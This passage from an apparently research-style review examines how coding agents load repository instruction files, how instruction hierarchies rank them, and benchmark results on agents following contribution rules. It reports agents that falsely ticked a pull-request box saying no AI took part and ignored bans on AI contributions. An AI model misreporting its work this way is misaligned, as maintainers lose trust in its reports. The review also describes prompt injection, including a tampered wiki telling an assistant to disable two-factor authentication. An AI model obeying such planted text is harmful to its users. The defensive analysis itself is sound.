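A later change, *Add hierarchical agent prompt (#8996)*, added a message that lists more places where the files can be, including the top of the file system, the user's home folder and folders outside version control. The message also gives examples of what the files may contain, including required wording for a pull-request description, which would cover a disclosure. OpenAI ships different base instructions with different models, so a user can't assume that every Codex model receives the same text.

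Anthropic expects the model to find information that is already in the repository and users to write down the rest. It advises users who generate a CLAUDE.md with the `/init` command to add instructions that the model "wouldn't discover on its own". The `/doctor` command proposes cutting directory layouts and dependency lists from a long file, since the model can work those out from the code. It keeps pitfalls, reasons and conventions that differ from a tool's defaults.

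This works for facts about the code, which the model will usually come across while doing the task. The model could also find the disclosure rule in the repository, but fixing the refund code gives it no reason to open the guide. A maintainer deciding what to leave out of an instruction file should ask whether the task itself will lead the model to the information, not just whether the information exists somewhere in the project.

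### How a rule's route affects its standing

Codex assigns a role to each piece of text it sends to the model, which helps determine how much weight the model should give a rule in that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the roles in decreasing order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier messages). In Bolin's example, the model opens a README with the `cat` command, and the text comes back as the output of a tool call.

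*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex CLI both put instruction files in a user message before the task. Claude Code introduces the text with "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex adds a heading and wraps the text in an INSTRUCTIONS tag. A CONTRIBUTING.md that the model opens itself arrives as tool output instead, like Bolin's README.

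Developers train models to treat these two routes differently. The idea goes back to a 2024 paper on the "instruction hierarchy", in which a model should follow system and user messages ahead of text returned by tools. OpenAI (2025) sets out the current ranking in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version has five levels of authority: root (rules that no message can override), system, developer, user and guideline (defaults that can give way to context). Tool output ranks below all five and has no authority by default, so the model must treat any instructions in it as information. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise updates from December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to the ranking.

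For Codex, the ranking gives roughly this result:

| Text | Role in the model's input | Authority by default |
|---|---|---|
| `developer_instructions` in the user's settings | Developer | Developer level |
| AGENTS.md loaded by the harness | User | User level |
| Request typed by the user | User | User level; replaces earlier conflicting text at that level |
| CONTRIBUTING.md opened by the model | Tool output | None, unless a higher instruction delegates some |

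The option in the first row lets a user place a rule at a higher level than the instruction files. Claude Code's equivalent is the `--append-system-prompt` flag, which adds text to the system prompt. The user has to pass it at launch, so Anthropic recommends it mainly for scripts and automation.

The INSTRUCTIONS tag makes the second row less certain than it looks. OpenAI's Model Spec treats XML-tagged text as untrusted even inside a user message, which, read literally, could deprive AGENTS.md of its authority. The lines that OpenAI added to Codex's system prompt remove most of the doubt because they require the model to obey these files. They also cover a nested AGENTS.md that the model finds by itself. Although that file arrives as tool output, a higher-ranking instruction has already given it authority.

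The lines also describe the loaded files as part of the *developer* message, whereas Bolin puts them in a user message, as do Xu and Wu. Either the delivery method changed or the wording was imprecise. The difference matters only if a file conflicts with something the user typed, and then OpenAI's prompt gives precedence to the user.

### What a found rule can and cannot do

Most rules a model finds don't conflict with anything. If CONTRIBUTING.md calls for a disclosure and no one has given instructions about pull-request descriptions, the model can add it. Xu and Wu point out that an agent with no instruction on a question will follow tool output, such as the recommended steps in an error message.

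OpenAI also makes an exception for project files. When a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, the model should normally follow AGENTS files, README files and relevant code comments, because the user has implicitly delegated authority to these sources. OpenAI added this clarification in October 2025. It doesn't mention contributing guides, but the same reasoning applies to them.

The exception depends on relevance and risk. The model should ignore instructions in tool output that are unrelated to the task, and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer. An instruction to include a disclosure line clearly passes this test, but if the same guide said to delete old branches before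 submitting, the model would probably need to ask.

A found rule's lower standing matters when two texts disagree. Suppose AGENTS.md tells agents to keep pull-request descriptions to one sentence, while CONTRIBUTING.md requires a paragraph on how the contributor used AI. A model that has read both has a reason to write one sentence, because the harness supplied that rule as an instruction. Xu and Wu found the same preference for an instruction file when it contradicted the project's existing code, and they attribute it to the different routes by which the two reach the model. A found rule may also conflict with the harness's own guidance. Anthropic advises users to turn off Claude Code's built-in rules for commits and pull requests if their CLAUDE.md sets its own.

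So requiring the model to search would bring more rules into the context, but the model still wouldn't give them equal weight. An author can partly correct this by writing in AGENTS.md, "Before opening a pull request, read CONTRIBUTING.md and follow it." This tells the model when to look and gives the guide the authority of the instruction file. Xu and Wu found that a similar sentence giving existing code precedence over documentation had a large effect when placed in the user's own instruction file. They didn't test contributing guides, but the mechanism should be the same. The model still has to act on the sentence at the right time, so copying a short rule into AGENTS.md is safer.

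How a file is loaded can also change the text the model receives. Claude Code removes block-level HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md before loading it, so that maintainers can leave notes to each other without using up context. If the model opens the same file with the Read tool, the comments are included. A rule that a maintainer has commented out may therefore still reach the model occasionally.

### Why the ranking exists

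If every instruction in every file had the user's authority, anyone able to write a file that the agent reads, such as a downloaded package or a saved web page, could command the agent. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Text that looks like data contains an instruction, and the model carries it out with the user's permissions. Xu and Wu accept that the ranking is a reasonable defense against such attacks, though they object to its effect on outdated instruction files.

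OpenAI wants the model to judge how far to trust a source partly by where it comes from and how much control the user has over it. An AGENTS.md checked into the current directory is likely to be more trustworthy than a `stuff.txt` in a downloads folder, and the model shouldn't trust a random web page at all. A source the user has named can still be unsafe. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered them. The assistant should point out the suspicious steps, such as turning off two-factor authentication, and ask for confirmation before making any changes.

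A harness that loads files by name does so without the benefit of this judgement. Anyone who can put text in the right AGENTS.md gets it delivered as an instruction. The file's location is decent evidence of who approved it in a project where maintainers review every change, but much weaker evidence in an unfamiliar repository the user has just cloned. The best reason for harness makers not to search more widely is that each additional file name or folder causes more people's text to be treated as instructions. If the model finds the file itself, the text is treated only as information.

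As one compromise, Claude Code shows a dialog asking the user to approve imports from outside the launch directory. Rules files that are symbolic links to such places need the same approval. In ordinary sessions, Claude Code skips the dialog for imports in the user's own `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, because the user wrote that file. It does not follow instruction-file links to network locations, because just looking up such a path can contact the computer it names.

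The dialog guards against a project importing files from elsewhere on the machine. It doesn't help with a harmful line written directly into the project's CLAUDE.md, because that line needs no import. In that case, the remaining protections are the model's judgement, the user reading the file, and limits on what the agent can do.

### Whether every agent needs the same rules

Wider discovery also assumes that each agent *should* receive the rules of the whole repository. Two days after Anthropic announced support for AGENTS.md, Sarajčić (2026) rejected that assumption in *I don't want AGENTS.md*. He makes Kogen, a tool that gives each agent instructions for its particular role, so he has a professional and perhaps commercial stake in the question, but his argument doesn't depend on that stake.

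Sarajčić distinguishes agents that plan, implement and review. The planner should question the request, the implementer should work from the requirements already agreed, and the reviewer should stay independent of the implementer's reasoning and look for what the implementer missed. If they all share one file of instructions for building the software, the reviewer starts from the implementer's view of the problem. If the file forbids changes, the implementer can't work. If it contains every exception, each agent has to work out which paragraphs apply to it. Sarajčić would give each role its own instructions and put rules for everyone into mechanisms that can enforce them.

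His second objection is that AGENTS.md standardises little more than a file name, since each harness decides for itself how to find, combine and interpret the files. The differences between vendors' search rules support this, although Anthropic has since fixed one of his examples, that `/context` did not list AGENTS.md.

According to the AGENTS.md site, projects need a predictable place for instructions, and the alternative to a common file was "another proprietary file" for each tool. With a common file, a maintainer has one document to write and correct, even if harnesses interpret it differently. Many rules also don't depend on the agent's role. The ban on rotating API keys without notice applies to both planners and builders, and a reviewer needs to know about it to spot a violation.

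Sarajčić makes a good point about reviewers, but he doesn't measure how much a shared file harms them. His solution also requires control over the harness. A company can give its reviewing and building agents different instructions, but an open-source project can't, because contributors choose their own agents. Some of the project's rules are hard to check automatically too. For example, a program can verify that a pull request contains a disclosure, but not that the disclosure is true. A file with a well-known name is therefore one of the few ways maintainers can give instructions to agents they didn't configure.

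### Rules that bind the user

When an agent contributes to an open-source project, the person who gives it the task often didn't make the project's rules. For example, a user might ask an agent to fix a bug and open a pull request in a project that bans AI contributions. The user may not know about the ban, or may want to go ahead anyway.

OpenAI's chain of command has no level for the maintainers. Their ban counts as part of a user message if it is in a loaded AGENTS.md, and as tool output if the model finds it in CONTRIBUTING.md. In the first case, OpenAI's rule for instructions at the same level favours the later one, which is normally the user's request. Under the convention on the AGENTS.md site, explicit chat prompts also override everything in the file. This convention makes sense for a team's own repository, where the user may make exceptions, but it works badly for a stranger's project,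 where the user has no right to waive the maintainers' rule.

OpenAI's guidance gives the maintainers some weight. The model should consider the likely preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction, and it may politely object to a request. But it should respect the user's final decision and must not appoint itself an enforcer of laws or morality. This suggests that an agent that finds a ban should tell the user before it submits anything. Preparing a fix on the user's own machine may do no harm, but submitting it to the project could. If the user didn't know about the ban, the warning may be enough.

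Yang and colleagues count an agent as compliant with a ban only if it declines to contribute and gives the policy as its reason. They want model developers to train agents to treat "do not contribute here" as a successful outcome, and harness makers to check finished work and name any rule it violates. Since most of the agents they tested ignored a ban even when it was in AGENTS.md, they advise projects to enforce bans outside the agent, for example by requiring human review or running a bot that closes pull requests written by AI.

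The harness's ordinary search can't find some third-party rules, such as the Rust policy on a project website. Even if the model fetches the page, text from the web has the least authority. The user can solve both problems by reading the policy and typing its requirements into the request, which gives them user-level authority from the first step. The maintainers can ask for this in the pull-request template, but they can't ensure that the user reads the template before the agent fills it in.

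## What surveys of repositories show about where rules are written

Several research groups have counted where maintainers put rules. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 public GitHub repositories for an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md at the root. These were all the repositories that GitHub's search returned on 16 October 2026 with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, the usual measure of popularity), a change in the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages. The sample excluded archived repositories and forks, which are copies of other projects.

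Of these repositories, 6,006 (26.3%) had at least one of the two files. The share was 23.2% among projects with fewer than 5,000 stars and 59.6% among the 89 projects with more than 100,000. Including the formats of Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and other tools raises the total to only 29.1%. A harness that looked for both names at the root would therefore find a file in nine out of ten projects that have any of these files.

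Like any survey of files, the census can't show what an agent loaded, and it also leaves out files in subfolders, private code and the many small projects. In *AgentTorrent*, Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) required at least 10 stars, regular activity and signs of real engineering, such as tests. They found agent configuration files in 10,944 of 40,901 projects (26.8%), so about a quarter seems a fair estimate for active projects generally.

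### Growth across GitHub

Sharma counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files on GitHub on 27 November 2026, about 70 times as many as in August 2025. The recent figures come from GitHub code searches that Sharma ran in September and November 2026, excluding forks and archived repositories. For earlier dates, Sharma used the Internet Archive's copies of the AGENTS.md website, which shows the result of the same query. Those copies give only "over 20k" for August to December 2025 and "over 60k" from January 2026, so the growth curve has just four points, two of them rounded. Growth averaged about a third per month over the whole period, but between September and November 2026 the count rose by 46%, or about a fifth per month.

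Sharma found 719,000 repositories with a root AGENTS.md and slightly more with a root CLAUDE.md. In Zarzycki's sample of popular projects, however, AGENTS.md leads by 4,954 to 3,440, so the extra CLAUDE.md files must be in less popular projects, where perhaps a single developer uses a single tool. Among popular projects that adopted an instruction file between January and August 2025, 73.7% started with CLAUDE.md, compared with only 17.1% of those that have adopted one since May 2026.

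### Two root files, two sets of rules

In the census, 2,388 repositories have both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md at the root. Most of their maintainers avoid keeping two texts. CLAUDE.md points to AGENTS.md in 1,540 repositories, and AGENTS.md points to CLAUDE.md in 182. In 598 repositories, each file has content of its own. In the remaining 68, the two files are identical copies or both link to the same third file.

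The table combines Zarzycki's counts with the vendors' documented loading rules, for a user who starts each tool at the root with default settings.

| Root files | Repositories | Codex loads | Claude Code loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md only | 2,566 | AGENTS.md | AGENTS.md |
| CLAUDE.md only | 1,052 | Nothing | CLAUDE.md |
| Both, with the same text through a link, an import or a copy | 1,623 | The shared text | The shared text |
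| Both; CLAUDE.md only mentions AGENTS.md in words | 140 | AGENTS.md | The mention |
| Both; AGENTS.md only imports or mentions CLAUDE.md | 27 | The import line or mention | CLAUDE.md |
| Both; CLAUDE.md imports AGENTS.md and adds to it | 101 | AGENTS.md | Both texts |
| Both, with separate content | 497 | AGENTS.md | CLAUDE.md |

The last two rows make up the 598 repositories in which two agents can start work under different rules. Where CLAUDE.md imports AGENTS.md, only Codex misses rules, namely those written only in CLAUDE.md. In the other 497 repositories, each tool misses the rules that appear only in the other file. The total of 598 depends on how short a CLAUDE.md has to be to count as a pointer. Zarzycki's limit was 300 characters, and other limits give totals between 450 and 775.

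Discovery is a bigger problem in the 1,052 projects with only a CLAUDE.md. Codex doesn't load those projects' instructions unless the user has added CLAUDE.md to the file names it accepts. Until September, Claude Code users had the same problem in the 2,566 projects with only an AGENTS.md.

In 784 repositories, the shared text depends on a symbolic link, which may not work on Windows.

In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined by hand how much the separate texts differ. They took 1,000 repositories in which coding agents had submitted pull requests, matched sections on the same topic from different instruction formats within a repository, and had two people compare 386 pairs. In 126 pairs, the sections gave the same guidance in different words. In 198, they gave different but compatible information. In the remaining 62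 (16.1%), an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed, although it could follow both sections in every pair.

The main example is Dawarich, an app for tracking location history. Its AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while its CLAUDE.md requires a rival program, Biome. Codex reads AGENTS.md by default and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, so the two agents follow different formatting rules for the same code.

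Shanto and colleagues count the 198 compatible pairs as consistent, which is reasonable if an agent reads both files. An agent that loads only one file misses what is in the other, and by that measure two thirds of the pairs differ. Some of the differences are deliberate, since half of the pairs apply to different folders or components.

AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are also hard to keep consistent when a repository has both. The two files typically cover nearly the same topics but share few headings, so a maintainer who edits the "Running tests" section in one may not notice the "Test commands" section in the other.

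### What maintainers write in them

The median project in the census has 818 words of instructions for its agents, and 90% have at most 3,010. Root files alone will therefore seldom reach the 32 KiB limit at which Codex stops loading instructions.

Zarzycki used language models to divide the files into 341,852 statements and sort them by kind and subject. Nearly every project (98.2%) has at least one rule. On average, about half of a project's statements are rules, 30% are descriptions, and the rest are references such as commands and pointers. Rules on code conventions appear in 74.4% of projects, rules on building and delivery in 72.6%, and rules on version control and collaboration in 58.0%.

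Rules about disclosing AI help are rare. Of the 1,345 files the census found with a rule on pull-request descriptions, 5.7% (about 77) require the agent to disclose AI use. Around a quarter include an instruction to fill in the project's pull-request template, which may contain its own disclosure rule. Among files with commit-message rules, 7.4% forbid crediting an AI and 3.5% require it, so an agent that always or never credits itself will break some project's rule.

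These subject figures are rough. Zarzycki coded 60 statements without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on the subject area in only 43% to 50% of cases. Agreement on whether a statement was a rule or a description was much higher, at 82% to 83%.

For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 root instruction files from 1,925 repositories where agents had contributed, and labelled a sample of 332 by hand. Testing appeared in 75.9% of the sample and architecture in 68.1%, but security in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%.

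Zarzycki applied the same categories to the census and, after correcting for the model's tendency to assign too many labels, found security in 28% of files and performance in 15%. Shanto and colleagues report averages of 29.9% for security and 33.6% for performance across four formats. The samples differ, and the gap on performance suggests that the coders also defined that category differently. All three studies find that most instruction files have no section on security. A project without one may have security rules in a document that no harness loads or in an automatic check.

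### Rules outside the root file

About half of the 1.4 million AGENTS.md files that Sharma counted are in subfolders, which the census did not search. Shanto and colleagues included subfolders and found 1,677 AGENTS.md files in roughly 408 repositories, or about four per repository. A few very large projects may have raised that average considerably. A Codex session started at the root of a project with four such files would load at most one of them.

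Maintainers also spread rules over several files by importing one into another. Baltes and colleagues found 10,662 imports in 2,170 repositories. In 176 repositories, the imported files import further files. A harness that doesn't expand imports loads none of the imported text.

Some instruction files only point the agent to another file. In a February 2026 snapshot of 2,853 repositories, Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, found 497 such references. Of these, 301 pointed from a CLAUDE.md to an AGENTS.md, and some others pointed to a README.md or CONTRIBUTING.md. The study counted imports and plain sentences together, so its total doesn't show how many of these documents a harness would load by itself. The census separates the two for CLAUDE.md files that defer to AGENTS.md, and only 140 of those 1,540 files leave AGENTS.md for the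 model to open.

References to other documents within a longer file are more common and less certain to work. Among the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues labelled, 26.8% list further documents or links. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) call a reference "blind" if the file doesn't explain what the other document is for. ("Smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of poor design.) They confirmed 14 blind references in the instruction files of 100 popular projects. One file says that a plugin system is planned and adds only "See `docs/plugin-reorg.md` for details." The model has to open that document to find out whether it matters to its task. Dos Santos and colleagues quote an article warning that Claude often ignores a bare path, but they did not test this.

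More and more projects use skills. Galster and colleagues found them in 158 of 2,853 repositories (6%) in February, and Baltes and colleagues found them in 3,218 of 10,944 (29%) in November. The second survey covered more tools and a broader set of projects, but that probably doesn't explain the increase.

dos Santos and colleagues would move still more text into skills. They class task-specific instructions in the main file as "skill leakage" and confirmed it in 29 projects. One of them, quickemu, a tool for running virtual machines, gives every session the steps for adding a new operating system, which would suit a skill. The most frequent leaked subjects, however, were testing (10 cases) and workflow (8), which includes pull requests. Those rules are easier to miss in a skill, because an agent fixing a bug may not look for them. The catalogue of smells comes from 14 web articles about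 good practice, and dos Santos and colleagues did not measure whether removing a smell improves an agent's work.

The most common smell, confirmed in 58 projects, is repeating rules that a linter already enforces. The copy uses up context, but it gives the model the rule before the linter rejects its code. Losing the copy does little harm as long as the linter runs.

A few files are in places that no tool searches. Baltes and colleagues list paths that resemble configuration but have no effect, such as `.claude/memory`, and note that Cursor ignores a README.md inside its own rules folder. The surveys don't count rules on websites, because they all collect files from repositories. They miss a policy like Rust's, which has its own web page, unless someone also copied it into a file.

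### How often maintainers update the files

Xu and Wu write that most instruction files are never updated, and cite two studies. The first, *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 441 private repositories from 27 companies and reports that developers committed 73.8% of AI configuration files once and never changed them.

That figure describes files rather than repositories, and only 217 of the 441 repositories had any such files. It also covers settings, agent definitions and skills as well as instruction files. The history runs from January 2025 to February 2026, so the newest files had little time to change.

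Instruction files in public projects look much better maintained. In the census, maintainers had edited 81.8% of instruction sets (a project's two root files taken together) after creating them. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found more than one commit for 59% to 67% of files, depending on the tool. dos Santos and colleagues found that 24 of their 100 files hadn't changed since creation, although all 24 projects had remained active. Shanto and colleagues report a higher share, with only one recorded change for 40.4% of files, but their history covers only pull requests in one dataset and misses other edits. Popular open-source projects have more people to notice mistakes, so neglect may well be worse inside companies. The company figure shouldn't be generalized to all instruction files.

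An edited file can still contain old rules, because maintainers add instructions more often than they delete them. Of 100 later changes that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read by hand, 66 added instructions and only 19 deleted any. dos Santos and colleagues confirmed contradictory instructions in 16 of their 100 files. In the file for inkline, a library of interface components, one line places new components in `packages/ui/components` and a later line places them in `packages/components`.

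In the second study that Xu and Wu cite, *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for references to code that no longer exists. They ran an existing checker for README files on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. The checker extracts anything that looks like the name of a function, file or other code element. It flags a name as stale if the name was in the source code when the maintainers first committed the instruction file but is missing now.

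The checker flagged at least one name as stale in 82 repositories (23.0%). Of 18,048 references, 230 (1.27%) were stale by this test, and the median affected repository had one. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged names and judged 32 to be genuinely stale; the rest were false alarms or unclear. A single false alarm is enough to put a repository among the 82, so the true share could be noticeably lower. On the other hand, the checker ignores references that maintainers added in later edits, so it could miss some stale ones. Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that the method works, not as a precise estimate.

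In one genuine case, the AGENTS.md of mistral.rs, a program for running language models, still mentioned a script that had been removed. Xu and Wu give an example from Codex's own repository, where an AGENTS.md contained an instruction for 24 days to update a document that the maintainers had already deleted.

Projects can run this kind of check automatically whenever the code changes, using Git's search command. It catches a deleted script but misses a convention that the team has dropped if the old names are still in the code. For 13 days after the team at Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a skill file for agents still listed version 18. A search for "React" would not have revealed the error.

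## Experiments on whether agents look for rules they were not given

Two benchmarks from 2026 recorded what agents read while they fixed real bugs in projects with written rules. In RepoComplianceBench, agents had to decide on their own to look for the rules. In SWE-CC, agents received a web address for the rules and an instruction to read them first. In most runs of both benchmarks, the agent worked without any text from the rule documents.

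### Agents with no help

Yang and colleagues built RepoComplianceBench from the AI policies of 102 open-source communities, which they split by hand into 455 rules. The benchmark tests four types:

- *Refuse* rules ban AI contributions.
- *Disclose* rules require the contributor to say that AI helped.
- *Verify* rules require certain checks before submission.
- *Handoff* rules reserve a step, such as opening the pull request, for a human.

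The researchers then searched about 16,200 recently closed issues in these communities' repositories and selected 106 simple, self-contained bugs from 49 repositories. In every case, the rule under test was in the policy file before anyone fixed the bug. Each agent received a copy of the repository from that time, with a rebuilt history so that it couldn't look up the solution. It had to commit a fix and complete a pull-request description that started from the project's template, but nothing was sent to the real project.

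A program checked simple facts, such as whether a test had run. A language model judged the rest against written criteria and had to cite evidence from the session log. Uncertain cases counted as non-compliance.

Each agent worked under three conditions: without help, with a *reminder* in AGENTS.md, and with a *quotation* there. The reminder stated only that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's AI policy. The quotation gave the rule word for word. If an agent broke the rule when working without help, it received one *feedback* message in the same session, which named the broken clause and asked for a correction.

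The agents opened the policy file in 12 of the 347 unaided runs. Of the 248 violations, 242 came from runs in which the agent never opened the file, and six from runs in which it did. Because agents left the policy unopened in 96.5% of these runs, almost any group of them would show a similar share, so the 242 violations don't prove that unread rules cause violations. Comparing the unaided runs with those in which AGENTS.md already contained the rule is a better way to measure the value of discovery.

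The table shows the number of compliant runs out of all valid runs. The feedback rows show how many runs the agent corrected, out of those that received the message.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Unaided | 7/30 | 5/30 | 12/30 | 11/30 |
| | Reminder | 4/29 | 9/29 | 18/30 | 11/30 |
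| | Quotation | 6/30 | 18/30 | 23/30 | 23/30 |
| | Corrected after feedback | 17/23 | 11/25 | 18/19 | 18/19 |
| Verify | Unaided | 14/26 | 1/25 | 23/25 | 11/26 |
| | Reminder | 12/25 | 2/25 | 21/25 | 12/26 |
| | Quotation | 12/26 | 2/26 | 23/25 | 11/26 |
| | Corrected after feedback | 13/14 | 27/27 | 2/2 | 16/19 |
| Refuse | Unaided | 0/29 | 0/29 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| | Reminder | 0/28 | 0/29 | 1/30 | 0/30 |
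| | Quotation | 0/27 | 0/29 | 3/30 | 0/30 |
| | Corrected after feedback | 4/27 | 2/30 | 0/30 | 7/30 |
| Handoff | Unaided | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/10 |
| | Reminder or quotation | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| | Corrected after feedback | 3/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/10 |

When agents didn't disclose their help, it was often because they hadn't found the rule. With the rule in AGENTS.md, Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its help in 23 of 30 runs, up from 11. Both OpenAI models improved by a similar amount, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't improve.

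GPT-5.3-Codex's failure to run required checks, by contrast, had little to do with finding the rule. It ran them in 1 of 25 unaided runs and in 2 of 26 with the rule in its context, but every time after a feedback message. Unlike the quoted rule, that message came from the conversation, arrived after the work was finished and pointed to a specific omission, and the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. The feedback also required a checker that knew the relevant rule and recognised the violation, which a project would have to supply.

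Finding a ban hardly changes what agents do either. With the ban in AGENTS.md, only GPT-5.5 ever declined to fix the bug, in 3 of 30 runs. The test is strict, though, because an agent that prepared a fix and warned the user about the ban would still fail. The ban also conflicted with the user's direct request.

Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that a reminder, a quotation or feedback raises disclosure to 77–97% and verification to 90–100%. Their counts support this only for feedback, and not for every agent. GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% on disclosure because it often named the wrong company. Both it and DeepSeek-V4-Pro signed some pull requests as "Claude".

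The researchers had copied the template into the description file for the agent to complete. Some agents falsely ticked a box in it declaring that no AI had taken part, which shows that they had seen the template. Some of the unaided disclosure may therefore be a response to the template. The opening rate of 3.5% measures whether agents looked for a policy file, but they could still come across a rule in another way.

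Most cells contain 25 to 30 runs, so a difference of one or two runs could be chance. A result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11.6%, and 0 out of 9 with one as high as 33.6%. The handoff figures are therefore very rough. The results are also limited because the experiments used simple bugs. A hard bug might lead an agent to read more of the repository and come across the rules, or it might keep the agent busier and make it even less likely to look for them.

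### Agents with the address of the rules

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) made the search much easier. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, covers contribution rules in general, such as how to format a commit message or where to put a test. It uses the 500 bugs from 12 open-source projects that make up SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents. A language model divided the projects' contributor documentation into 1,759 individual obligations. The researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory and that a program could check, either in the finished work or in the log of how the agent produced it.

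The researchers tested four models in two harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line, and OpenHands, which also gave it a web browser. In one condition, the task prompt contained the web address of the project's guidelines and a sentence in bold: "Fetch and read those guidelines before you start any work". In the prompt for mini-SWE-agent, they also stated that the network was available. In the other condition, the researchers put the extracted rules into a local file and used nearly the same words to tell the agent to read it. Each combination of model, harness and condition covered 500 tasks, for a total of 8,000 runs.

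On average, the agents tried to fetch the online guidelines in 28.9% of runs and obtained some policy text in 12.6%. They opened the local file in 91.6% of runs. All figures in the table are percentages, and the violation figures are percentages of the rules that applied to a run and that the program could judge.

| Model | Harness | Tried to fetch the guidelines | Obtained policy text | Opened the local file | Violations with web address | Violations with local file |
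|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | mini-SWE-agent | 50.0 | 13.2 | 100.0 | 48.2 | 32.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenHands | 75.6 | 43.2 | 100.0 | 44.7 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 10.0 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenHands | 2.8 | 1.0 | 98.6 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 34.8 | 10.6 | 100.0 | 38.7 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenHands | 51.0 | 31.6 | 100.0 | 36.2 | 28.8 |
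| Kimi K2.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 3.6 | 0.2 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 43.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenHands | 3.6 | 0.6 | 91.4 | 42.8 | 37.6 |

Averaged over the eight combinations, supplying the rules reduced violations from about 43% of applicable rules to about 34%, a drop of about a fifth.

This slightly understates the local file's effect on an agent that read it, because some agents in the web condition had already obtained policy text and some in the other condition never opened the file. The share of runs with the rules in context rose by 79 percentage points (from 12.6% to 91.6%), and violations fell by just under 9 points. If the effect is proportional, having the rules in context in every run rather than in none would reduce violations by about 11 points, from roughly 44% to 33%, which would still leave three quarters of them.

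Some of the remaining violations may be faults in the checkers. Two engineers reviewed 150 of them and accepted an estimated 87%. Most checkers also only approximate their rule. For example, Django's rule is that commit messages should be in the past tense, and the checker looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or is on a list of irregular forms. For the 294 checkers that test their rule exactly, the average violation rate fell further, from about 46% to 33%. That is somewhat over a quarter of the violations, so failed discovery still explains only part of the shortfall.

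Even that part may be too large, because the local file was also condensed. The online guidelines for a large project run to dozens of pages and include explanations and advice for other readers. The local file listed the obligations one by one, at an average of 12 words each, and the researchers had written the checkers from the same list. They also exempted this file from mini-SWE-agent's limit on tool output, which cuts the middle out of anything longer than 10,000 characters. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of finding the rules with the benefit of receiving a short, complete version of them. A third condition, with the original pages saved locally, would have separated the two.

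Of the 823 rules, 304 never applied in any of the 8,000 runs, often because they concern work that isn't part of fixing a bug, such as retiring an old function. The models were also mostly small, fast versions, so the largest models from the same companies may do better.

### Rules that a model cannot guess

Supplying the rules helped far more with some subjects than with others. In SWE-CC, compliance with rules on Git and commit messages rose from about 62% to 89%, averaged over the two harnesses. For language and framework style, it rose only from 84% to 86%. Dang and colleagues explain that models write idiomatic code by default, so they follow many style rules without reading them. Commit conventions are more arbitrary. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask, another Python web framework, prohibits one.

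Compliance with rules on AI assistance also rose, but only from about 18% to 29%. It stayed low partly because some of the rules concern a human contributor. Eighteen checkers, most of them for AI policies, test rules of this kind, such as one requiring the contributor to certify that they have read and understood the change. An agent working alone can hardly comply with such a rule, even if it has read it.

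A smaller experiment suggests the same conclusion. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Qwen 3.5 Flash extended a function in Jinja, a Python library for templates. The model wrote tests, updated the function's documentation and passed all 171 functional checks. It also added the note on version changes that Jinja's contributing guide requires, perhaps because nearby functions have one. But it didn't add a changelog entry, which the guide also requires, and the code it was editing contained no reminder to add one.

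He and colleagues then tried searching for the rules in advance. Their program, RepoNorm, collects a project's rules from its documents and code, checks them against the repository and sorts them by the files they apply to. On 121 tasks with three models, agents given this collection complied with contribution requirements 32% to 45% more often than agents with no added guidance. These gains are relative, so a 32% gain could mean a rise from 50% to 66%. Across all kinds of rules, the gain was only 7% to 11%. With all three models, agents given automatically generated documentation of how the code works complied less often than agents given RepoNorm's collection. An agent can apparently understand a codebase well and still not know what its maintainers expect from a contribution.

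In a sample of the rules RepoNorm collected, 86% were correct, so some of the guidance agents receive from such a tool will be wrong.

### What agents read in ordinary work

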